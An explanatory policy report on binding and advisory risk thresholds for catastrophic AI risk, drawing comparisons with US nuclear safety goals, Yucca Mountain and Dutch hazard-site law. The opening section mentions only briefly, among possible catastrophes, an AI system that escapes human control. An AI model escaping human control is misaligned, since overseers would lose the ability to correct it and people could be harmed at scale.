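# Binding and advisory thresholds for catastrophic AI risk

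## What makes a risk threshold binding or advisory?

A risk threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a company or public authority treats an activity as needing extra precautions or as too dangerous to go ahead. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants, aircraft and rockets have used thresholds for decades, often expressed as numbers, such as a maximum chance of a fatal accident per year or per flight. More recently, developers and legislators have begun to set them for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage. Such harm could come, for instance, from a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a system that escapes human control. These thresholds mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

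A threshold is binding if crossing it has a legal consequence that the regulated party cannot decline. It is advisory if it guides a decision but the decision-maker may lawfully depart from it. Laws and policies can give the same numerical threshold very different effects. Crossing it may be illegal, may oblige a company to prove that its product is safe or to file a report, or may only give officials something to consider. Most proposals for AI use one of several intermediate forms between a pure command and pure advice.

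### What a threshold measures and what crossing it does

AI thresholds measure four different things. A severity threshold defines a catastrophe by the size of the harm, without specifying its probability. California's SB 53, a disclosure law passed in 2025, sets its threshold partly at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

A probability limit caps the chance of a defined harm over a stated period or activity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set one out in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a guide to how it makes decisions. Under the guide, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches an equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use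 a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

The other two measures are stand-ins for risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the most heavily regulated class of such models.

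Compute and capability are popular stand-ins for risk because they are easier to measure. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts and can test a finished model's abilities. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people want to use it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk would be the ideal test of when more safety measures are necessary, but they judge current risk estimates too unreliable to decide cases alone.

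Thresholds differ in what happens when they are crossed, as well as in what they measure. Crossing a trigger threshold starts duties, such as testing or reporting, without implying that the risk is unacceptable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and report the results of adversarial testing. An acceptance limit is the level above which a risk is unacceptable. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set such limits, at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Compute is a poor acceptance limit because banning all models above a certain amount of compute would ban harmless models along with dangerous ones.

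An acceptance limit can also work indirectly, by determining where a trigger is set. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer first state how much risk is too much, then build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. The developer uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

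*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often neglect the outside conditions that affect how likely it is. A threshold built this way may correspond to a level of risk that nobody has chosen.

### Degrees of legal force

The weakest form is a private commitment, such as the Seoul promises and most frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. A company that sets its own threshold can usually change it. Similarly, under HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for the agency's own staff, an employer whose own standard is stricter than the law requires may relax it to the legal level.

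Official guidance comes from a public body but leaves the decision open. HSE puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public whom others expose to a danger for society's benefit. It describes its figures as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense".

A stronger form is a legal duty for a company to publish its own policy and follow it, as SB 53 requires. The company still chooses most of the policy's contents. The threshold is binding in a limited sense, because the company cannot opt out of the consequences of ignoring its policy, though it may still be free to rewrite it.

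A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from a fact, such as the amount of compute used to train a model, unless the affected party proves otherwise. It shifts the burden of proof to that party, who loses if neither side has much evidence. Because the risks of AI are hard to estimate, a presumption may determine the outcome of many cases by itself.

A binding rule with waivers makes violations illegal but lets an official excuse a particular party. US aviation works this way. Its benchmark for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, and the regulator can grant exemptions from the certification rules behind that benchmark.

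The most binding kind of threshold is a statutory limit without exceptions. The best-known American example is the Delaney Clause in food law, which the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, describes as a ban on authorizing any food or color additive shown to cause cancer in humans or animals. The ban applies regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits.

How binding a risk threshold is depends on who wrote it, what happens when someone crosses it, who is allowed to depart from it, and who can enforce it.

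| Degree of force | Who wrote it | What follows from crossing it | Who may depart from it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private commitment | The company | Whatever the company promised | The company | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Official guidance | A public body | Scrutiny and a need to explain | Any decision-maker with reasons | Nobody directly |
| Duty to publish and follow one's own rule | The company, under a statute | The steps in the company's own document | The company, by amending the document | A public authority |
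| Rebuttable presumption | Legislature or regulator | A legal status with duties attached | A party that proves its case | Regulator and courts |
| Binding rule with waivers | Legislature or regulator | A breach of the law | A party with a waiver | Regulator and courts |
| Statutory limit without exceptions | Legislature | Prohibition | Nobody, short of a new statute | Regulator, or a court if the regulator fails to act |

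Who sets a threshold affects its legitimacy as well as its enforcement. In early 2025 the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop with experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes the workshop, where participants acknowledged that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" contains value judgments and that numbers can hide them. Because of these value judgments, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own.

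### ALARP and fixed limits

British safety law relies mainly on a duty to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than on fixed numerical limits. The duty is central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, but the test for it was set out earlier, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

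Suppose a plant operator could install another safety system at cost *C* to prevent harm valued at *B* in money. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator should install it if *C* is less than *B*. Under ALARP, the operator must install it unless *C* is grossly larger than *B*. This roughly means installing it whenever *C* is less than *kB*, where *k* is greater than one and rises with the size of the original risk. HSE assigns no general value to *k* and tells its staff that no simple formula exists, but it gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified.

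A plant can therefore comply with ALARP at a higher level of risk than its neighbor if reducing the risk further would cost far too much for the safety gained. The safer neighbor can be in breach because it skipped a cheap improvement. Unlike a fixed limit, which changes only when someone amends it, the duty can change when new technology makes a precaution affordable or new evidence shows that a hazard is larger or smaller than people believed.

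On its own, ALARP would allow an activity with a very high risk if every way of reducing that risk were expensive enough. HSE therefore applies the duty between two thresholds. Above a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, the activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Below 1 in a million, HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Between these thresholds, people may tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits if the risk is ALARP.

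Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

### Force on paper and force in practice

A nominally binding threshold can be advisory in practice, as the pesticide dispute in Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) shows. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed four pesticides as food additives when no evidence linked them to cancer. In 1988 it found that all four were carcinogens. The Delaney Clause prohibited carcinogenic food additives, however small the risk, but the EPA refused to revoke its approvals because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA thus treated an absolute prohibition as advisory until a federal appeals court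 ruled against the agency in July 1992.

British guidance on good practice is advisory in form but works much like a rebuttable presumption. It sets out the control measures that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law. An employer may lawfully use other measures, but must then demonstrate to HSE that they control the risk at least as well. Many employers will find it cheaper to follow the guidance.

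The level of a threshold also matters. HSE's upper limit on a worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year. In 1999/2000 the death rate in agriculture, one of the most dangerous industries, was 1 in 12,984, about thirteen times lower, so making the limit mandatory would have changed very little. The agency concedes that its upper limits ["rarely bite"](#). HSE also took firm enforcement action against landlords who had avoided the cost of simple gas safety checks, even though the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the line for broadly acceptable risks.

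### Deciding in advance or case by case

Precision and legal force are separate properties, since ALARP is binding but contains no number, and the 1 in 10,000 line is a precise number but isn't binding. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the standard economic treatment of how much to specify in advance, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit, its content before people act. A court or regulator gives a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did.

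Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to gather the information and decide where to draw the line beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the standard requires, and an adjudicator has to do so again in every dispute. As a simple model, suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time it is applied, a standard costs *S* to write and *s* each time, and either would be applied *n* times. The rule is cheaper overall when *R* + *nr* is less than *S* + *ns*, or when *n* exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case.

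People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule set in advance will cover some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct.

Some features of frontier AI favor standards and others favor rules. Few companies train frontier models, so *n* is small, and the technology changes so fast that legislators may have to rewrite a rule every few years. Both points favor standards. But a standard gets much of its content from disputes about past conduct, which come too late if that conduct has already caused a catastrophe. A developer also knows its own models and costs better than any regulator does, and it can use that advantage when officials decide case by case.

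A rule also needs something people can measure. Participants at the OECD workshop doubted that aviation-style probabilities could carry over to AI, because data on past incidents is scarce and general-purpose systems can cause harm in many ways. Others replied that nuclear experts began to discuss thresholds when their industry was still new. Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They recognize that a limit fixed in advance keeps a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Giving the limit more legal force would strengthen both effects, so it makes sense only where someone other than the company can check the estimate.

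### Rigidity, litigation and erosion

A rigid threshold is hard to correct when it turns out to be wrong or out of date. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its authorization of the dye Red No. 3 in food and ingested drugs "as a matter of law", after a petition cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer at high doses. The agency noted that the hormonal mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans, but under the Delaney Clause this made no difference. Rigidity is a particular worry for AI because the metric itself can become obsolete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to provide ways of replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

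Exposure to litigation is how easily someone can use a court to block, delay or compel the application of a threshold. A company may sue to escape a rule, and an outsider may sue to have it enforced, as in *Les v. Reilly*. Exposure tends to be greater when the legal consequences are heavier and when the facts are easier to dispute. An auditor can check training compute against records, whereas each side would bring its own experts to dispute an estimated probability of catastrophe. Courts have little basis for ruling on a private commitment, so the company avoids lawsuits but others have no remedy if it breaks the commitment.

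A threshold erodes when exceptions, postponements, redefinition or revision loosen it. The EPA's exception for negligible risks eroded the Delaney Clause in this way. After the court rejected the exception, the pressure to loosen the clause shifted to Congress, which removed pesticide residues from its scope in 1996. A rule with no lawful exceptions is harder for officials to weaken, but its rigidity can build support for repeal.

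Redefinition is harder to notice. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Each release can then pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. Loosening a threshold is sometimes justified. HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than previously thought. But a developer that raised a capability threshold only because a rival had released a similar model would have no such evidence.

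## What did nuclear regulation gain and lose by keeping its risk goals advisory?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has had numerical safety goals since 1986 but has never made them binding. Because the goals are advisory, the agency can use uncertain risk estimates in routine decisions without defending each one in court, and it can set aside a risk measure that is meaningless for a new kind of reactor. But nobody outside the agency can enforce the goals, and the NRC has repeatedly used them to justify not requiring further safety improvements.

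### From a health goal to a reactor figure

The NRC began developing the goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. It was responding to the recommendations of a presidential commission on the accident, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). The NRC published a trial version in 1983 and the final policy statement in 1986.

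The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that people should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

Two "quantitative health objectives" define these goals numerically. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of dying in other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

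Checking a plant directly against these objectives means modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses for every serious accident, so the NRC uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly chance that the fuel overheats and breaks down. Large early release frequency is the estimated yearly chance that a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. A neighbor's yearly risk of being killed by either kind of event is its frequency multiplied by the chance that it would kill that person. In a 2007 study of possible rules for future reactors, NRC staff used pessimistic values for that chance of death and found that a plant meeting the working figures for the two frequencies would also meet both objectives.

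| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| Health objective (0.1% of background) | 5 × 10^-7, or 1 in 2 million | 2 × 10^-6, or 1 in 500,000 |
| Working figure per reactor-year | Large early release: 10^-5 | Core damage: 10^-4 |
| Assumed chance that the event kills a given neighbor | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-7 |

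The objectives cover only deaths. In a paper on revising the goals, NRC staff (1998) wrote that Chernobyl had shown environmental damage to be a major part of the harm a severe accident does to society. They also noted that annual averages can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as some stages of a shutdown. The Commission approved work on a revision but cautioned the staff against including too many quantitative guidelines (NRC, 1999). The agency still cites the 1986 statement.

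### How a goal without legal force shapes decisions

The binding test in the Atomic Energy Act is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Neither Congress nor the NRC has attached a number to it. In its response to comments on new reactor rules, the NRC (2026) said that compliance with its regulations "may be presumed to assure adequate protection". Those regulations are mostly engineering and management requirements, such as those for emergency cooling and quality assurance. A plant is not legally required to keep its calculated risk within the safety goals, and doing so does not guarantee that it complies with the regulations.

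The goals influence decisions partly through Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998. It covers plant owners' requests to change their license terms on the basis of risk estimates, for example to test a pump less often. If the change would raise core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year, the staff will normally consider it. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, they will consider it only if the plant's total stays below about 1 in 10,000. They do not normally consider larger increases. The corresponding figures for large early releases are ten times lower.

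Besides passing the numerical test, the owner must keep to the regulations (or request an exemption), preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and monitor the results. Like HSE's guidance on good practice, the guide is optional but convenient to follow, so its advisory numbers influence binding licensing decisions.

The goals also matter when the NRC wants to impose new requirements on existing plants. Under its backfit rule, the agency can generally do so only if the changes would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The restriction does not apply to changes needed for adequate protection, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

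Travers, then head of the NRC staff, wrote that the policy statement "was not a regulation" but influenced the guidelines for these backfit decisions. The guidelines use figures derived from the goals to screen proposals. A new requirement that would reduce core damage frequency by less than about 1 in 100,000 per year is usually dropped, unless the containment building would also be likely to fail. In 1990 the Commission instructed its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", a role the 1986 statement had not given them.

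After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC considered making plants move spent fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner. An NRC study estimated that a fire in a pool in Pennsylvania could displace around four million people. Few of them would die, because most would leave in time. The risk was therefore far below the health objectives. The staff judged the safety benefit too small to justify the cost, and the Commission dropped the idea in 2014. In 2015 it also declined to require filters on the vents of certain reactors, whose estimated risk was well within the goals.

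Both decisions may have been right, given the costs, but they show that an advisory goal can restrict the regulator more than the regulated company. A plant can exceed the risk levels set by the goals without breaking the law, while officials need a strong justification to require more safety than the goals call for. The choice of what to measure also mattered a great deal, since a goal that counted displaced people could have led to a different debate about the pools.

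### What a policy statement cannot settle

An agency can adopt a policy statement more easily than a regulation, but courts give it less weight. The NRC learned this in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a federal appeals court case (Third Circuit, 1989) about a separate policy statement on severe accidents. In that 1985 statement, the NRC had concluded that existing plants "pose no undue risk to public health and safety".

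A citizens' group challenged the operating license for the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, seeking to have the NRC study design changes that could reduce the consequences of a severe accident. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions and the alternatives to those decisions. The NRC refused to consider the design changes, arguing that the plant already provided adequate protection and that the policy statement had dealt with severe accidents.

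The court rejected both arguments. On the first, it held that a finding of adequate protection does not remove the need for environmental review, according to ELR's summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989). On the second, it held that the policy statement was not a rule and that the NRC had not examined the alternatives carefully enough to exclude them at every plant. The value of a design change could depend on the plant and how many people lived nearby. The court required the NRC to consider the alternatives, but not to install any of them.

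The next year, another court reached a similar result in a case about training for plant staff. Congress had told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance establishing training requirements. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (ELR, 1990) that a policy statement with nonmandatory elements did not satisfy that instruction.

A formal regulation later gave the NRC more protection than its advisory goals had. Under that rule, a plant seeking a longer license need not repeat the severe-accident study if the agency has already considered one for that plant. When an environmental group demanded a new study for the Limerick plant, the NRC relied on the rule and won in the D.C. Circuit in 2016. An advisory threshold therefore reduces one kind of litigation, because nobody can sue a plant for exceeding it, but the agency cannot use it to dismiss an argument that a statute allows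 someone to raise.

### The attempt to write the goals into law

In 2019 Congress directed the NRC to create a licensing system suited to reactors of any design, which led to a new set of regulations called Part 53. The main version of the staff's 2023 draft would have required plants to meet the two health objectives, which had been advisory for 37 years.

In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024), the Commission "disapproved codification" of the objectives and told the staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of a plant's total risk and a method for calculating it. NRC approval of that measure would not by itself show adequate protection, and the operator would not have to demonstrate continuously that the plant met it. To keep applicants from changing the measure freely, the Commission also asked the staff to find ways of requiring prior approval for changes.

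Both industry and safety advocates objected to the revised proposal. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, called the remaining requirement a "back-door" attempt to restore the health objectives. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the risk measure moved to guidance. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, thought the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Other commenters asked for a specific number or warned that the NRC would hold similar applicants to different standards.

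One commenter argued that developing a new risk measure takes years and several layers of approval, so applicants would adopt the health objectives instead. If that is right, the objectives will become nearly mandatory without the legal scrutiny a binding limit would receive. The NRC replied that the objectives are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others. It kept the requirement for a risk measure in the regulation because moving it to guidance would remove "a foundational element of the regulatory framework".

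The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Its central provision on total risk requires an applicant's risk measures to satisfy objectives that are "acceptable" to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety", but it contains no number (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, 2026). Applicants are therefore bound to have a risk measure, but they negotiate its numerical value with the NRC.

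The NRC had a technical reason for this flexibility as well as a legal one. "Core damage" has no clear meaning in a molten salt reactor, for instance, where the fuel may already be liquid. A law that capped the chance of core damage at the familiar 1 in 10,000 would have held some applicants to a limit on something they could not define.

The rulemaking also produced a small example of how a binding threshold can distort behavior. The proposed rule would have required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced certain safety margins by 25%. A commenter warned that this would give designers an incentive not to claim margins, to avoid a review. The NRC agreed that a specific percentage could cause problems in practice, removed it from the rule and left the matter to guidance.

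### What the overhaul of 2025 and 2026 changes

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and speed up licensing. It called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on credible risks. The NRC published its main response, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, as a proposal in July 2026.

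The order asked for firmer thresholds, but the NRC put the new ones in draft guidance. These thresholds sort accidents by how often the initiating event is expected to occur, and rarer accidents would receive less demanding analysis. Because the figures are not in the regulation, an applicant can justify a different approach without requesting an exemption. The same proposal would also let applicants depart from the agency's general design criteria without exemptions.

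Another part of the proposal would give legal weight to the figures derived from the safety goals. A plant owner can already modify its plant without a license amendment if the change causes no more than a "minimal increase" in the likelihood of accidents or equipment failures. The NRC would let owners use small changes in core damage frequency and large early release frequency to show that they meet this test, though exceeding the 1986 goals would still not be a violation.

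Checking the figures becomes more important when they carry more legal weight. Yet the proposal would also let owners change some of their calculation methods without the prior review now required, provided they had an acceptable program for testing their models. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule narrowing the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues. The agency expects this to make better use of the committee's expertise, but it reduces outside review of cases that look routine.

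The NRC has proposed loosening another flexible standard. US radiation rules require exposures to be "as low as reasonably achievable", a requirement related to the British ALARP duty. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), a second July proposal would remove that language but leave the numerical exposure limits unchanged, so operators would no longer have a general duty to reduce exposures below those limits where they reasonably can.

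### A binding number: Yucca Mountain

The United States chose a binding numerical limit for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set a radiation standard for the site "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in 1995 that the highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the repository closed. It found no scientific basis for stopping the assessment at 10,000 years and recommended extending it to cover the period of peak risk, within about a million years.

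In 2001 the EPA nevertheless set a limit of 15 millirem per year for only the first 10,000 years, citing consistency with other waste rules and the growing uncertainty of longer projections. Nevada and environmental groups sued because they considered the period too short. The Nuclear Energy Institute sued over a separate groundwater standard, which it considered unnecessary. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because the EPA had rejected the scientific advice that Congress had told it to follow. The court upheld the groundwater standard and did not decide what period would be safe.

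The EPA did not finish a replacement until 2008. It kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit for the period after that, up to a million years. The binding standard therefore gave Nevada a number it could enforce in court, which opponents of a reactor never had under the safety goals. But the government spent years without a settled standard, and the new limit for later generations was much looser than the one for earlier generations.

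The case also shows that a binding limit does not require an operating record, since nobody has operated a waste repository for 10,000 years, let alone a million. Regulators made the limit usable by fixing assumptions that science could not settle, such as that the exposed person would live like current residents of a nearby valley and drink two liters of local groundwater a day. They also required a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead of proof. In a review completed in 2015, NRC staff found that the planned repository would meet the dose limits but recommended against authorizing construction, partly because the government lacked the necessary land and water rights. By then, political opposition had stalled the project.

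### Which lessons depend on long experience

The NRC adopted its safety goals almost three decades after the first commercial-scale US reactor began operating, and 11 years after its first full study of reactor accident risk. By then engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed, which they could combine in a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces how individual failures lead to an accident and estimates the chance of each sequence. Without such models, regulators would have little basis for applying a rule about increases in risk of 1 in a million per year.

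Operating experience cannot directly confirm the headline risk figures. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have suffered severe core damage. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the NRC's working figure of one per 10,000. The reactors differed too much in design, age and oversight for the average to describe any one plant, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about estimates based only on models.

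The quality of the risk models has also been uneven. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the studies left out spent fuel pools. The NRC has since endorsed technical standards for risk assessments, but in its 2024 direction on Part 53, the Commission told staff not to use them as a strict checklist, partly to accommodate simpler reactor designs.

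New reactors lack much of the evidence available for existing plants. To help fill this gap, the NRC completed a rule in October 2026 that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. This still assumes that a demonstration reactor and its commercial version will behave similarly.

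Frontier AI has no operating record comparable to nuclear power's, so a regulator could not simply copy the NRC's practice of judging small changes in risk numerically. The legal lessons do not depend on such data. A policy statement would not excuse an AI regulator from a statutory duty to consider alternatives, and a goal that counted only deaths would still omit other kinds of catastrophe.

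## What happened when the Netherlands made a major-hazard risk limit binding and Britain did not?

In 2004 the Dutch government set a binding limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of death at most homes near hazardous sites such as chemical plants and fuel depots. British regulators use the same figure, along with several others, only as guidance. The Dutch limit gave residents a uniform minimum of protection and led to improvements at most of the worst sites, but it depended on standardized calculations, public money and a number of exceptions. The British approach leaves more to judgment, and companies' duty to reduce risk doesn't end when they meet a fixed limit. There is too little data to tell which approach has made people safer.

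### How the Dutch figures became law

Dutch governments began setting risk figures in the early 1980s, first for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a car fuel. The figures were policy goals without a basis in statute. Courts used them as a starting point when reviewing official decisions, but it was unclear whether they were binding, according to the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004). A new LPG filling station had to keep a set distance from existing homes, but planning law let a municipality allow new homes right beside it afterwards.

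In 1993 the environment minister promised to put the figures into law. Officials then spent years debating which level of government should set them and when local authorities could depart from them. Work sped up after a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded in 2000, killing 23 people. The resulting decree on external safety, known by its Dutch abbreviation Bevi, took effect in October 2004.

Bevi's main measure was the yearly chance that a person who stayed continuously and unprotected in one place would die as a direct result of an accident at the plant. Points with equal risk form a contour line on a map. Authorities could not allow new "vulnerable" buildings, which included most homes, hospitals, schools and large offices, inside the one-in-a-million contour. The limit applied both to permits for plants and to zoning plans for the surrounding land, which closed the gap that the filling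 stations had exposed.

For less vulnerable buildings, such as shops, small offices and scattered houses, the same figure was only a target. An authority could exceed it if it had weighty reasons and stated them. Whether Dutch law made the figure binding depended on how many people would use a building, how long they would stay and how easily they could escape.

### An advisory value for large accidents

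A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people are exposed. A house and an apartment block on the same spot have the same individual risk, although an accident could kill far more people in the block. The Netherlands therefore also considered group risk, the yearly chance that one accident kills at least a given number of people.

The benchmark for group risk was called the orientation value. It was 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. These points follow the formula *F* = 0.001/*N*², where *F* is the yearly chance and *N* the number of deaths:

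- For 10 deaths, *F* = 0.001/100 = 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000.
- For 100 deaths, *F* = 0.001/10,000 = 10^-7, or 1 in 10 million.

An accident that is ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times as rare. If only the average number of deaths mattered, ten times as rare would be enough. Under the formula, one accident with 100 deaths counts as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and a 1 in 5 million yearly chance of a toxic release that would kill 120. The chance of at least 10 deaths is the sum of the two, about 1 in 192,000, which is within the orientation value. But the chance of at least 100 deaths is 1 in 5 million, which is twice the orientation value for that many deaths. An authority could still license the plant or approve more homes nearby if it gave its reasons.

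Those reasons had to cover how many people were in the area, how the group risk compared with the orientation value, what could reduce it, and whether people could escape and emergency services could cope. The authority also had to ask the regional fire service for advice. The government left the value itself advisory because it was hard to establish whether a particular zoning decision met it, so a binding limit would have been difficult to enforce. It planned to decide by 2005 whether to regulate group risk by law.

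*Beleidsdoorlichting externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Blekemolen, Bos and colleagues, 2013), an independent review for the infrastructure ministry, cites an earlier evaluation which found that the duty to give reasons had extremely limited demonstrable direct influence on group risk. Municipalities only partly carried out the duty. They were unsure of its purpose, considered it less urgent than other issues and found it hard to fit into their decision-making. The evaluation did find an indirect benefit, since authorities shared more information and paid more attention to emergency response.

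### How the binding limit fared

A binding probability limit needs an agreed way of calculating the probability. The ministry prescribed one for complex sites, including a specific computer program, Safeti-NL, and a manual for using it. For more than 90% of the sites covered, authorities could read the required distance from a table based on the type of site, the substances present and the safety measures in place, without a separate risk calculation. This made the limit easy to apply and left fewer assumptions to argue about.

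Blekemolen and colleagues report that the standard method gave little or no credit for some safety measures, so a company could make its plant safer without changing the official result. The quality of risk analyses and the expertise of municipalities also varied greatly. The limit applied to each site separately, because adding up the risks from neighboring sites would have been hard to administer. A home near several plants could therefore face a total risk above one in a million without any site breaching the limit.

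Authorities had two deadlines for existing sites that broke the new limit. Where the risk to a vulnerable building exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year, they had three years to bring it below that level. They had until January 1, 2010 to meet the one-in-a-million limit. Until then, a company could modify an existing plant if the risk did not rise or, for the most dangerous plants, if it came down to 1 in 100,000.

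The clean-up of LPG stations was nearly complete by 2011. Authorities had dealt with about 130 of them, and 17 still broke the limit. Large industrial sites took longer. Of roughly 65 cases identified in 2004, 14 were still unresolved in October 2012, almost three years after the main deadline. The government spent €12.5 million on compensation for LPG stations and about €125 million on some other individual cases. In most other cases, companies could comply by taking safety measures, without compensation. The government also gave provinces and municipalities €20 million a year for much of the period to build expertise. Blekemolen and colleagues suggest that this funding may have done more than the decree to draw attention to safety.

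The decree contained several exceptions from the start:

- Fireworks storage and most explosives storage fell under separate rules, based on how far the effects of an explosion could reach.
- Less vulnerable buildings that already stood too close to a plant could stay, because the government considered the cost of removing the risk disproportionate.
- The minister could postpone the 2010 deadline for an area, or accept its existing risk permanently, if a weighty interest required it. The risk still could not exceed 1 in 100,000, and the plant had to have taken all reasonable measures.

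The definitions also made the limit more flexible. A later decree on pipelines, published in Staatsblad (2010), classed some houses as less vulnerable if they stood in a row running at roughly a right angle to the risk contour. The people in those houses were no safer than other residents at the same distance, but the binding limit did not protect them.

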